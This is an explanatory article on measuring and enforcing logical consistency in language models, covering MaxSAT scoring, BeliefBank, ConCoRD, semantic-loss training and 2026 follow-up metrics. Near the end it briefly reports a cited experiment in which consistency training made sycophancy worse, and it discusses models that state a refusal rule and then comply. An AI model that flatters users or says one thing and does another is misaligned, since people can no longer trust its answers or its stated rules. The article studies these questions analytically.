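MaxSAT can represent rules without exceptions as hard clauses, which every acceptable set of verdicts must satisfy, and rules with exceptions as soft clauses, which a set of verdicts may break for a penalty equal to the clause's weight. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) applies this division to problems such as scheduling, where the hard constraints determine which schedules are possible and the soft ones represent the user's preferences.

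In the penguin example, the two rules about penguins could be hard, but "if Pip is a bird, Pip can fly" must be soft. If all three were hard, no acceptable set of verdicts could include "Pip is a penguin", because Pip would have to be both able and unable to fly. A mistaken hard rule is much more damaging than a mistaken soft one because it can rule out the correct verdicts altogether.

A clause can also consist of a single statement. Huntsman and Thomas point out that this is a simple way to give priority to evidence. Making "Pip is a penguin" a hard clause has the same effect as requiring that statement to be accepted in Thagard and Verbeurgt's foundational problems, and making it a soft clause has the same effect as the evidence weight in their discriminating problems.

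Huntsman and Thomas warn that common ways of translating more complex rules into clauses don't preserve weights. For example, "if Pip is a penguin, Pip is a bird and can't fly" becomes two clauses, one for each half. Someone who accepts "penguin" and gets both halves wrong has broken one rule but loses its weight twice. An extra variable r, meaning "this rule holds", fixes this. The rule's weight goes on a soft clause containing only r, and two hard clauses require each half of the rule whenever r is true. Breaking one or both halves then makes r false, which loses the weight only once.

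Hard clauses are awkward for scoring answers that a model has already given. In MaxSAT, answers that break one hard clause are as unacceptable as answers that break many. A researcher can get around this by reporting the number of broken hard clauses separately from the share of soft weight.

### Satisfying rules by rejecting everything

One-way rules have a serious weakness of their own, because a model that accepts none of their conditions can't break any of them. With all three rules soft again, accepting all three statements scores 6/9, but rejecting all three scores 9/9.

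Rejecting everything would be correct if Pip were a spider, but it also scores 9/9 if Pip is a penguin. With one-way rules, unlike two-way constraints, reversing every verdict can change the score, but here the asymmetry favours rejection.

One-way rules also raise the score that a model can get by chance. A clause with two different statements is false for only one of the four combinations of verdicts, so verdicts chosen by coin toss satisfy three quarters of the weight on average, compared with half for two-way constraints. A score of 0.75 on one-way rules is therefore not evidence of consistency.

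One response is to add the model's own answers as soft clauses, as *BeliefBank* (Kassner et al.) does. Suppose a model accepts "Pip is a penguin" and we give that answer a weight of 5, which raises the total weight to 14. Rejecting everything now satisfies only 9/14, because it overrides the model's answer. Accepting "penguin" and "bird" while rejecting "can fly" satisfies 12/14, the maximum. Keeping "penguin" means breaking rules with a total weight of at least 2, so if the answer's weight were below 2, the best solution would reject "penguin".

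Adding these clauses prevents a solver from discarding a model's answers for the sake of consistency, but it doesn't solve the scoring problem. If the model had rejected all three statements, the added clauses would be "not a penguin", "not a bird" and "can't fly", and its answers would satisfy those too. Only a clause from another source, such as someone's observation that Pip is a penguin, would lower the model's score.

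### Counting only the rules that apply

A better remedy for scoring is to ignore rules whose conditions the model rejects. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) defines two rates. The global violation rate is the share of all examples in which a model breaks at least one rule. The conditional violation rate is the same share taken only over examples in which at least one rule's condition holds. *BeliefBank* calculates the conditional rate over individual rules instead of examples and reports one minus that rate as its consistency score.

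With weights, the corresponding score is

satisfied weight of applicable rules / total weight of applicable rules,

where a rule is applicable if the model accepts its condition. The two denominators give very different results for Pip:

| Accepted statements | Share over all rules | Share over applicable rules |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9/9 | undefined |
| can fly | 9/9 | undefined |
| bird | 7/9 | 0/2 |
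| bird, can fly | 9/9 | 2/2 |
| penguin | 5/9 | 3/7 |
| penguin, can fly | 2/9 | 0/7 |
| penguin, bird | 7/9 | 7/9 |
| penguin, bird, can fly | 6/9 | 6/9 |

A model that accepts only "bird" scores 7/9 over all the rules, the same as one that gives the true answers about a penguin. But all 7 units come from rules about penguins, which don't apply because the model rejects "penguin". The only rule that applies is "if Pip is a bird, Pip can fly", and the model's answers break it, so its score over applicable rules is 0/2. Counting only applicable rules also brings the chance level back to one half, because the applicable weight across the eight rows totals 36 and the satisfied part totals 18.

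When no rule applies, the score is 0/0 and should be reported as undefined. Recording it as full consistency would be misleading, because the answers haven't been tested. Every result, defined or not, should include the total weight of the rules that applied, since 2/2 is much weaker evidence than 200/200.

Li and colleagues showed how much the two rates can differ. They tested BERT, a language model from 2018, after training it to judge whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. If sentence P contradicts sentence H, then H must also contradict P. On 100,000 pairs of sentences, the model broke this rule in 18.6% of cases. But among the pairs where it predicted a contradiction in at least one direction, it broke the rule 60.3% of the time. The global rate is low mostly because the model never predicted a contradiction in roughly 69% of the pairs. These are old results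 from a small model, but the two rates would be related in the same way for a new one.

Li and colleagues recommend using both the global and the conditional rate. A model can lower the global rate by making fewer predictions that meet a rule's condition, and the conditional rate doesn't show how often rules are broken across the whole dataset. Both rates fell when they added a training penalty for broken rules. A fall in the global rate alone could have meant that the model had only stopped predicting contradictions.

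Unlike the global rate, the conditional rate has the drawback of depending on how the researcher words a rule. "If Pip is a penguin, Pip is a bird" and "if Pip isn't a bird, Pip isn't a penguin" are logically equivalent, so they become the same clause and the same verdicts break them. But the first applies when a model accepts "penguin", and the second applies when it rejects "bird". Rewording this one rule changes the score of a model that rejects all three statements from undefined to 4/4.

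*BeliefBank*'s two rules for birds and fish, "if bird, then not fish" and "if fish, then not bird", are also equivalent. Including both makes sense for the conditional rate, because one applies when the model accepts "bird" and the other when it accepts "fish". In a MaxSAT solver, though, they are the same clause entered twice, so calling an animal both a bird and a fish incurs twice the penalty.

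### Low commitment

A model can also avoid contradicting itself by declining to affirm either a statement or its negation. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, measured this with pairs of questions. They gave a model some premises and asked whether a conclusion φ followed from them. In a separate prompt, they asked whether the negation, ¬φ, followed. They wrote p(φ) and p(¬φ) for the probability of YES to each question, scaled so that YES and NO add up to 1, and defined

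negation violation: v = max(0, p(φ) + p(¬φ) − 1)

commitment: c = p(φ) + p(¬φ).

It follows that v = max(0, c − 1), so any model with a commitment of 1 or less has no violation. A model that gives YES a probability of 0.90 for φ and 0.05 for ¬φ has c = 0.95. One that gives YES a probability of 0.05 for both has c = 0.10. Both models have v = 0, so violation alone doesn't distinguish them.

Mohammad and Hasan tested four open models, tiny by current standards, on 204 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic puzzles in ordinary language. They counted a model as deciding for φ if p(φ) was at least 0.60 and exceeded p(¬φ) by at least 0.10, and used the same rule for ¬φ. They counted the remaining problems as undecided.

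| Model | Mean commitment | Mean violation | Problems decided | Accuracy when decided | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 7.4% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 30.9% | 50.8% | 40.2% |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 41.7% | 56.5% | 44.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 79.4% | 34.6% | 34.3% |

Qwen2.5-3B had by far the lowest violation, but it decided only about 15 of the 204 problems. TinyLlama decided far more and had some violation on every one it decided. Both models were also less accurate overall than a program that always answered "true", which would get 39.2% because "true" is FOLIO's correct label for 80 of the problems.

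Low commitment is sometimes correct. For 62 of the problems, the premises settle neither φ nor ¬φ, so the correct answer to both questions is NO. A perfect reasoner would have a commitment of about 0 on those problems and 1 on the other 142, for an average of 0.70. Mohammad and Hasan treat an average of 1 as ideal, which would be right only if every problem had a definite answer. The breakdown by correct label is more useful than the average. Qwen2.5-3B left 94% of the true conclusions undecided, 92% of the false ones and 97% of the uncertain ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

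A mean commitment of 0.115 means that the model gave NO an average probability of about 0.94. Mohammad and Hasan call this abstention, but it looks more like a tendency to answer NO than like uncertainty, just as TinyLlama's results look like a tendency to answer YES. The problem of constant answers recurs here, with constant NO getting a better consistency score than constant YES.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Qwen2.5-3B had violations on 6.4% of problems and a mean violation of 0.025 across all problems. This implies an average of about 0.39 where violations occurred, but the largest violation reported for the model is 0.245. Mohammad and Hasan also report that commitment falls as models get bigger, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to 3B and from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to an 8-billion-parameter one. But the violations reported for the smaller Llama model imply a mean commitment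 of at least 1.10, while the reported mean is 0.841. The trend with size is therefore doubtful. The relation between v and c follows from algebra and doesn't depend on these figures.

### Unanswered questions

Many tests let a model answer "unknown", so we need to decide how to score a rule when one of its statements has no verdict. Suppose a model accepts "penguin" and "bird" but answers "unknown" to "can fly". Only the rule that penguins are birds can be checked. The score is 9/9 if we count the other two rules as satisfied, 4/4 if we leave them out, and 4/9 if we count them as failures.

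None of these is satisfactory, because the model's answers already conflict. Either verdict on flying would break a rule, with "no" scoring 7/9 and "yes" 6/9. A better score is the highest that any completion of the answers could reach, here 7/9. A MaxSAT solver can find it by holding the given verdicts fixed and choosing the missing ones. A model that answers "unknown" to everything would still get 9/9, so the share of questions it decided has to be reported too.

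Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, use a strict version of this test. They give a model a set of premises and several statements, and ask whether the premises entail each statement, contradict it or leave it unknown. They turn each definite answer into a logical formula and add nothing for "unknown". A solver checks whether the premises and all the definite answers can be true together. The premises are in effect hard clauses, so a set of answers either passes or fails.

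### The coherence gap and repair distance

The share of satisfied weight depends on how many rules the researcher happened to write. If a model wrongly accepts "Pip is a fish", it may break one rule or twenty, depending on how many rules about fish are listed. An alternative is to measure how much the answers would have to change to become consistent.

*Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry*, a 2026 proposal, defines two measures of this kind. A language model supplies candidate answers with preference scores, the rules are hard clauses, and a MaxSAT solver selects the consistent set of answers with the highest total preference. The coherence gap is the log-preference lost in moving from the model's highest-scoring answers to that set. The repair distance is the smallest number of answers that must change to reach any consistent set.

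If the preference scores are probabilities and each answer is scored separately, the penalty for reversing a verdict with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Both measures are then weighted MaxSAT problems with one soft clause for each answer. The minimum total weight of violated soft clauses is the repair distance if every clause has weight 1, and the coherence gap if each clause has weight ln(p/(1 − p)).

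Repair distance and the coherence gap can favour different repairs. Suppose the only rules are the two about penguins, both hard. A model accepts "penguin" with probability 0.99, rejects "bird" with probability 0.55 and accepts "can fly" with probability 0.55. Rejecting "penguin" makes the answers consistent with one change, so the repair distance is 1. But that change lowers the answers' total log-probability by ln 99, or about 4.6. Reversing the other two answers lowers it by only 2 × ln(0.55/0.45), so the coherence gap is about 0.40. Repair distance counts every change equally, while the coherence gap gives more weight to changing answers the model is sure of. That weighting is sensible if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy and harmful if the model is confidently wrong.

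Neither measure detects empty satisfaction. A model that rejects everything about Pip has a coherence gap and a repair distance of 0, because its answers are already consistent.

The solver's output includes a certificate that anyone can use to verify that the selected answers satisfy every rule and, optionally, that no consistent set has a higher preference. *Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* also proves that the selection problem is NP-hard even under severe restrictions, and connects it to older theories of how to revise beliefs with as little change as possible. Its abstract mentions proofs and templates for future benchmarks, but no experimental results.

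Salla and colleagues measured repair distance, which they call "revision cost". Their benchmark has 390 sets of premises on subjects such as scheduling and access control. When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question separately, an average of 1.9 answers had to change to restore consistency. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the average to 1.7, and taking a majority vote over 20 samples reduced it to 1.6. Voting makes each answer more stable but doesn't reconcile it with the others.

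Their own method checks each new answer with a solver. When answers conflict, the solver identifies a group that can't all be true, and the model proposes a revision, which the system accepts only if it passes the check. This lowered the revision cost to 0.3. Much of that drop follows from the method's design, since it searches for answers that pass the same kind of test. The rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is more informative, although majority voting reached 86% without any consistency check.

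A system could also reduce its revision cost by answering "unknown" more often. Salla and colleagues report no such increase, with the share of "unknown" answers staying between 17% and 19%. That is hard to reconcile with the results of a simpler version of their method, which replaces a conflicting answer with "unknown". For DeepSeek-R1, this version raised the share of consistent sets from 62% to 92%. With about five questions in each set, at least about 6% of all answers must have changed to "unknown", yet the reported share rose only from 18% to 19%. Both results can be right only if other answers changed from "unknown" to a definite answer. A stable share of "unknown" answers is more plausible for the full method, which can replace one definite answer with another.

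## Constraints from knowledge bases and inference models

The penguin example came with its rules and weights already set. To test a real model, a researcher needs hundreds or thousands of rules. One source is a knowledge base, a collection of facts that people have compiled. Another is an inference model, which judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. BeliefBank (2021) used a knowledge base, and a system called ConCoRD (2022) used inference models. The language models they tested are tiny by present standards, but newer systems build on their methods.

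### BeliefBank's rules and weights

Most of BeliefBank's rules come from ConceptNet, a large public graph of everyday knowledge. Kassner and colleagues chose 121 general concepts that appear often in it, such as "mammal", and left out ambiguous words such as "bat". They collected ConceptNet's entries about these concepts for six relations, including "is a", "has a" and "capable of", and turned each entry into a one-way rule. The entry (dog, HasA, tail) became "if X is a dog, X has a tail". They then removed false rules by hand, which left 1,836.

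They took exclusions from the category hierarchies in ConceptNet and in WordNet, a database of English words. They assumed that two categories directly under the same parent exclude each other. This is only roughly true, since "poet" and "novelist" are both kinds of writer and one person can be both. This method gave 388 exclusive pairs with two rules each, which brought the total to 2,612 rules.

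Kassner and colleagues also added weaker backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or…", where the alternatives include every listed animal that has a tail. These rules penalize rejecting everything.

The weights of 0.8 and 1.0 in Kassner and colleagues' examples are illustrations. In their experiments, all the forward rules and exclusions shared one weight, and all the backward rules shared another. To choose these two weights, they tried a grid of values on 1,072 statements about seven subjects, including the albatross, the daffodil and the computer, and kept the pair that gave the most accurate answers.

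The test set has 12,525 statements about 85 other subjects, all animals or plants. Kassner and colleagues labelled by hand only the statements that no other statement implied, and used the rules to infer the rest. The solver therefore enforces the same rules that produced part of the answer key. This accounts for some of its gain in accuracy, and where a rule has an exception, the solver's output and the key can both be wrong in the same way.

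### From an answer to a corrected answer

BeliefBank processes an answer in four steps:

1. The system asks Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, whether a poodle is a dog. Macaw answers "yes" with a confidence of, say, 0.9.
2. The answer becomes a soft clause, "a poodle is a dog". Its weight is 0.9 times a scaling factor that sets how much answers count against rules.
3. The system puts "a poodle" in place of X in the rules and turns them into clauses too.
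4. A solver called Z3 finds the verdicts that break the least total weight of clauses, and the system replaces any stored answer that differs.

For example, Macaw accepted both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate", which cannot both be true. Macaw also accepted that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have broken several other rules. The solver therefore correctly rejected "vertebrate".

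BeliefBank can also feed earlier answers back to the model. For example, Macaw changed its answer about the swallow's gills to "no" when the prompt began with its own earlier answer that swallows are not fish. The system adds three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant, chosen either at random or for relevance. To choose relevant beliefs, it uses the rules to find those that would conflict most with a "yes" or a "no". A "no" to "Is a poodle an animal?" would conflict with "a poodle is a dog", so the system adds that belief to the prompt.

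Kassner and colleagues asked the questions in ten batches, and the table gives the results after the last batch, in percent. Accuracy is the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the model accepts. A model that always answered "no" would have scored well on plain accuracy, because most of the statements are false. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfy.

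| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random feedback | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Relevant feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Relevant feedback and solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver's high consistency is unsurprising, since it is designed to satisfy the rules. Random feedback raised accuracy by 8.5 points but left consistency unchanged. Giving the model related facts can evidently correct its answers without making them more consistent with each other.

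The solver's accuracy also rose as answers accumulated, from 72.3% after the first batch to 85.8% after the tenth, although consistency fell slightly, from 98.2% to 96.0%. With more answers, more rules apply, and these help show which side of a conflict is wrong. In a brief trial, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs after the first batch, about six on average. This raised final accuracy and consistency by two points each, beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

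Most of Macaw's errors were false "yes" answers. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Exclusions are well suited to catching these errors.

The solver also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules link these traits to being a cat. Together, these rules outweighed both Macaw's answer and a strong rule supporting it. Three rules with a weight of 0.4 each are enough to overturn an answer with a weight of 0.9, even if all three rely on nearly the same evidence. A higher satisfied share can therefore come from a less accurate set of answers.

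Feedback can spread errors too. When the prompt included the false belief that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw stopped accepting that a poodle is a dog. The two answers were then consistent, but both were wrong.

### ConCoRD's constraints from an inference model

BeliefBank can only use rules that someone has already collected. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection), which uses an inference model to produce constraints for whatever answers a language model gives.

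In one of their examples, a model's most likely answer is "Tbilisi" both for the capital of Georgia and for the capital of Afghanistan. ConCoRD handles this as follows:

1. It takes several candidate answers to each question, with their probabilities. "Kabul" is the second candidate for Afghanistan.
2. A small language model turns each question and answer into a statement, such as "Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan", because inference models work best on full sentences.
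3. The inference model compares the statements in pairs and gives the most likely relation (entailment, contradiction, equivalence or none) with a probability q. ConCoRD discards relations below a chosen threshold.
4. The system builds a factor graph, which scores a combination of answers by multiplying numbers called factors.
5. A MaxSAT solver called RC2 looks for the combination with the highest product, with exactly one answer to each question.

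An answer with probability p contributes its odds to the product if the system selects it, and 1 if it doesn't. A relation contributes 1 if the selected answers satisfy it, and less if they don't:

belief factor = p/(1 − p) for a selected answer

relation factor = 1 if satisfied, 1 − q if violated.

Suppose the model gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.55 and Kabul 0.45 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 and Atlanta 0.1 for Georgia. The inference model finds a contradiction between the two statements about Tbilisi with q = 0.8.

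| Afghanistan | Georgia | Belief factors | Relation factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.22 × 9 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.82 × 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 1.22 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.82 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.09 |

ConCoRD keeps Tbilisi for Georgia, where the model was confident, and changes the other answer to Kabul. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes this a weighted MaxSAT problem. Each answer has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), the same quantity as in the coherence gap, and each relation has a weight of −ln(1 − q). A relation's weight rises from 1.6 at q = 0.8 to 4.6 at q = 0.99, so a wrong relation from an overconfident inference model can outweigh correct answers.

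To limit this, Mitchell and colleagues raise the belief factors to the power β and the relation factors to the power 1 − β. β ranges from 0, where only the relations count, to 1, where only the model's own answers do. The best values ranged from about 0.8 for yes-or-no questions about animals and plants to about 0.1 for questions from web searches, so β had to be set separately for each task.

They also introduced an "entailment correction" for statements that entail many others. If the model accepts such a statement but rejects a few of its consequences, perhaps by mistake, the highest-scoring repair may be to reject the statement itself, because an entailment holds whenever its condition is false. With the correction, an entailment gets the full factor of 1 only when both statements are accepted. If the condition is rejected and the consequence is accepted, the factor is √(1 − q). The correction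 raised accuracy in five of the six configurations they tested, by up to 4.5 points, but lowered it from 81.0% to 80.4% in the other.

### ConCoRD's results and errors

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on three tasks. The first used the BeliefBank questions. The second used ConVQA, which asks related questions about a picture, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?". The third used Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into a search engine. The ceiling in the table is the score for always choosing the best candidate answer.

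| Task and measure | Model | Alone | With ConCoRD | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, F1 | Macaw-Large | 83.1 | 91.4 | – |
| BeliefBank, F1 | Macaw-3B | 85.5 | 93.1 | – |
| ConVQA, accuracy | LXMERT | 65.6 | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| ConVQA, accuracy | ViLT | 78.4 | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| Natural Questions, word overlap (F1) | T5-Small | 20.7 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Natural Questions, word overlap (F1) | T5-Large | 31.4 | 32.8 | 39.3 |
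| Natural Questions, word overlap (F1) | T5-3B | 33.2 | 35.1 | 42.3 |

On the BeliefBank questions, consistency rose from 83.5% to 92.0% for Macaw-Large and from 87.1% to 94.7% for Macaw-3B. For ConVQA, Mitchell and colleagues report the share of question groups with every answer correct, which rose by five or six points. This measures accuracy as much as consistency. For Natural Questions, ConCoRD compares each candidate answer with a relevant sentence from a source document, rather than with the model's other answers. For example, a sentence about Australia's first capital changed the answer from Canberra to Melbourne.

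These results aren't directly comparable with the 2021 ones. Macaw-Large alone scored 83.1 here and 69.3 in BeliefBank's own tests, and the two studies count different numbers of statements and rules. A version of ConCoRD that used BeliefBank's written rules instead of the inference model's predictions allows a better comparison. With Macaw-Large, the written rules gave slightly higher consistency (93.4% against 92.0%) but lower accuracy (86.2% against 91.4%).

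Surprisingly, noisy constraints beat curated ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than strictly following written rules. Another possible reason is that the written rules, as they describe them, all have the form "if P, then Q" and exclude nothing. The inference model also finds contradictions, which matter a great deal when a model answers "yes" too often. Without contradiction constraints, Macaw-Large scored 82.7, slightly worse than with no correction.

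In all three tasks, about 70% of the changes ConCoRD made were improvements. On the BeliefBank questions with Macaw-3B, it made 723 good changes and 277 bad ones. Some failures arose before the inference step, because the correct answer wasn't among the candidates. In one ConVQA example, the system converted an answer into the wrong statement, and the inference model then missed the relation that would have corrected "background" to "buildings". In another, a wrong answer with high confidence caused the system to change a correct one.

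No inference model worked best on every dataset. The model that did worst of the three on both BeliefBank and ConVQA questions did best on Natural Questions, and Mitchell and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### Coverage and noise

Curated rules cover little, but someone has usually checked them. BeliefBank can't detect a conflict between two answers about kidney disease, because it has no rules on the subject. An inference model can compare any two sentences, but each comparison may be wrong. A set of 100 statements has 9,900 ordered pairs, so even if only 1% of the comparisons are false alarms, they add about 99 false constraints.

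Later work on fact-checking shows how much this depends on the inference model. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) split 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into separate claims, built a factor graph from the relations between these claims and Wikipedia passages, and calculated each claim's probability. The table gives the resulting F1, in percent, for two inference models.

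| Inference model | Each claim compared with its own passages | Each claim compared with all passages |
|---|---|---|
| Small BERT-type model | 66 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 83 |

Extra comparisons improved results with the better inference model but worsened them with the worse one. When each claim was compared with all the passages, the system judged 16 of about 31 claims per biography contradicted using the small model, and 2 using Llama. *FactCorrector* (2026) builds on this approach to correct long answers as well as assess them.

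The constraints from even a good inference model depend on facts as well as logic. To label "a sparrow is a bird" as entailing "a sparrow has feet", the model has to use what it has learned about birds. If it has learned the same error as the model under test, it may miss a conflict or create a constraint that favours the error. Written rules can also be false, but a person can read and correct them.

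### LoCo-LMs and the semantic loss

BeliefBank and ConCoRD leave the language model unchanged and run a solver on its answers. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) puts the constraints into training instead, so the resulting models, called LoCo-LMs, need no solver when they answer.

The training penalty is the semantic loss, which comes from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017). It treats the model's verdicts as independent random draws and calculates the probability that they satisfy a constraint:

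loss = −ln(total probability of the combinations that satisfy the constraint).

Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, a daffodil is mortal". Let p be the model's probability for "flower" and q its probability for "mortal". Only accepting "flower" and rejecting "mortal" breaks the rule, so

loss = −ln(1 − p(1 − q)).

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the rule holds with probability 0.37 and the loss is 0.99. Training can reduce this loss by raising q, but also by lowering p, which would satisfy the rule by making the model treat "a daffodil is a flower" as false. Calanzone and colleagues therefore also fix the condition to its known truth value. Since a daffodil is a flower, both statements must then be true, and the loss becomes −ln(pq), or 1.31. Lowering p now increases the loss. The model can learn from the rule that daffodils are mortal, without a label for that statement.

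A constraint on K statements has 2^K combinations of verdicts, so adding them up one by one becomes impractical as K grows. Calanzone and colleagues translate each constraint into a compact circuit that gives the exact sum. On BeliefBank's rules, the translation and the loss calculation together took about 2.5 milliseconds per constraint.

They trained Macaw-Large on facts about the seven subjects that Kassner and colleagues used to set their weights, and tested it on the 85 animals and plants. In the table, "condition facts" are 796 labelled statements that appear as conditions of rules. "Ordinary" training uses only the labels, and LoCo training uses the semantic loss. All scores are percentages.

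| Training | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 |
| None, with ConCoRD | 91 | 91 |
| Ordinary, condition facts | 3 | 72 |
| LoCo, condition facts | 96 | 99 |
| Ordinary, 10% of all facts | 91 | 90 |
| LoCo, 10% of all facts | 89 | 93 |
| Ordinary, 75% of all facts | 97 | 98 |
| LoCo, 75% of all facts | 95 | 98 |

Ordinary training on the condition facts failed. About 90% of the facts in the data are false, so the model learned to call nearly everything false. LoCo training avoided this and did better than ConCoRD. The comparison somewhat favours LoCo, though, because LoCo trained on labelled facts that ConCoRD used only to tune its settings.

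The semantic loss is most useful when someone has rules but few labels, because its advantage over ordinary training disappears when labels are plentiful. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier version of this work, describes ordinary training on 75% of the facts as a way to "cheat", because the model can learn the conclusions directly.

### Rules unseen in training

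Training on one kind of rule can make a model worse at another. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on negation (the model should accept exactly one of a statement and its negation), on if-then rules, or on both. The percentages in the table are averages over four prompt wordings.

| Training | Accuracy (F1) | If–then consistency | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 45 | 34 |
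| Negation | 22 | 14 | 48 |
| If–then | 98 | 99 | 1 |
| Both | 75 | 76 | 82 |

The model trained on if–then rules gave a statement and its negation the same verdict about 99% of the time, so it seems to have ignored the word "not". Someone who tested it only on if–then rules would have found it almost perfectly consistent. Training on both kinds of rule gave the best overall result, with some loss of accuracy. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 52 to 62. Calanzone and colleagues regard this effect on fluency as minor, and ordinary training raised perplexity much more, to 117.

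The scores behind the average for negation training differ even more sharply. The model's negation consistency was 92% when it had to answer "true" or "false", 100% for "yes" or "no", 1% for "correct" or "incorrect", and 0% for "right" or "wrong". Calanzone and colleagues trained with only two of these pairs, apparently the two with high scores. The model trained on both kinds of rule scored between 76% and 91% on all four pairs, so its consistency depended much less on the wording.

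A test of transfer to a new subject used EntailmentBank, which arranges statements about science into trees of inferences. One tree starts from "melting is a kind of phase change" and "the ice melts", and ends with the conclusion that the mass of the ice will not change. The test has 302 trees with 805 inferences. The model trained on if–then rules satisfied 98% of the inferences at every level, while the untrained model fell from 87% at the first level to 63% at the fifth.

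This result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because every statement in the test is true and a model that always says "yes" would get a perfect score. The trained model nearly did that, giving 2,557 "yes", no "no" and 78 invalid answers to the yes-or-no prompts. Its high accuracy on BeliefBank, where most statements are false, shows that it doesn't accept everything, but the EntailmentBank result can't show whether it followed the inferences. The model trained on both kinds of rule gave a mixture of answers and satisfied only about 69%.

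Calanzone and colleagues got more modest results in a test with ConceptNet that included false statements in training. They trained Llama 2 7B on rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and asked it about properties that 432 narrower categories inherit from them. Accuracy rose from 21% to 72% and if–then consistency from 63% to 80%, but consistency on the reversed rules ("if it isn't a mammal, it isn't a dog") fell from 84% to 59%.

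### Successors in 2026

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, use the quantity inside the semantic loss as a measurement. Their framework, ModelLog, takes facts from knowledge graphs, builds constraints from them and calculates the probability P that a model's verdicts satisfy each one. It then corrects for chance:

ρ = (P − P₀)/(1 − P₀),

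where P₀ is the share of all possible combinations that satisfy the constraint. P₀ is 3/4 for an if–then rule and 1/2 for a rule that exactly one of two statements is true. In the daffodil example, P = 0.37 gives ρ = (0.37 − 0.75)/0.25, or about −1.5, far worse than chance. With P₀ = 1/2, the formula becomes 2P − 1, the same rescaling as for two-way constraints.

Richardson and colleagues tested 12 models that had up to 14 billion parameters and had not yet been trained as chat assistants. The smallest Gemma 3 model beat chance on 80% of the examples of if–then rules, while the largest did so on 45%. This share also fell with model size for Llama 3 and Qwen3. Every model beat chance on less than a quarter of the negation examples.

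The decline with size is probably weak evidence about reasoning, and Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding from it that larger models reason worse. ModelLog derives its verdicts from the probability of the next word. After "A golden retriever is a", "dog" is a more natural continuation than "mammal", though both are true. Larger models were more likely to give the specific word a higher probability, which counts against them under the rule "if it is a dog, it is a mammal". ModelLog rescales the probabilities to allow for the number of plausible continuations, but the result may still depend more on what people tend to write than on how the model would answer if asked whether each statement is true.

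Salla and colleagues use a solver to repair answers, much as BeliefBank does. They prompt the language model to translate its own answers into logical formulas, so they need neither a rule collection nor an inference model. The method works for any subject that someone can state as premises, but a mistranslated answer can create a false conflict or hide a real one. They keep the logical language simple partly to limit such failures.

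Other recent work extends consistency losses beyond facts. Pres and colleagues propose a general method that scores any group of related answers and trains the model to maximise that score alongside the usual objective. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve the fit between a model's stated rules and its behaviour. If a model says it would refuse a request and then complies, training can improve the consistency score either by making it refuse or by relaxing the stated rule, and the score doesn't determine which should change.

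## Constraints stated by the model being tested

A researcher can also get the constraints from the model being tested. If the model answers that giraffes give live birth, the researcher can ask it for reasons, and it may answer that giraffes are mammals and that mammals give live birth. These reasons imply a rule that if both are true, giraffes give live birth. The researcher can then ask the model whether each reason is true. This approach needs neither a rule collection like BeliefBank's nor a separate inference model like ConCoRD's, and it works on any subject where the model can give reasons. Its drawback is that the same model supplies both the answers and the rules used to test them.

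### Maieutic prompting

An early version is maieutic prompting, named after Socrates' way of drawing out ideas through questions. Jung, Qin and colleagues (2022) used it in *Maieutic Prompting* to answer true-or-false questions with GPT-3, a 2020 language model.

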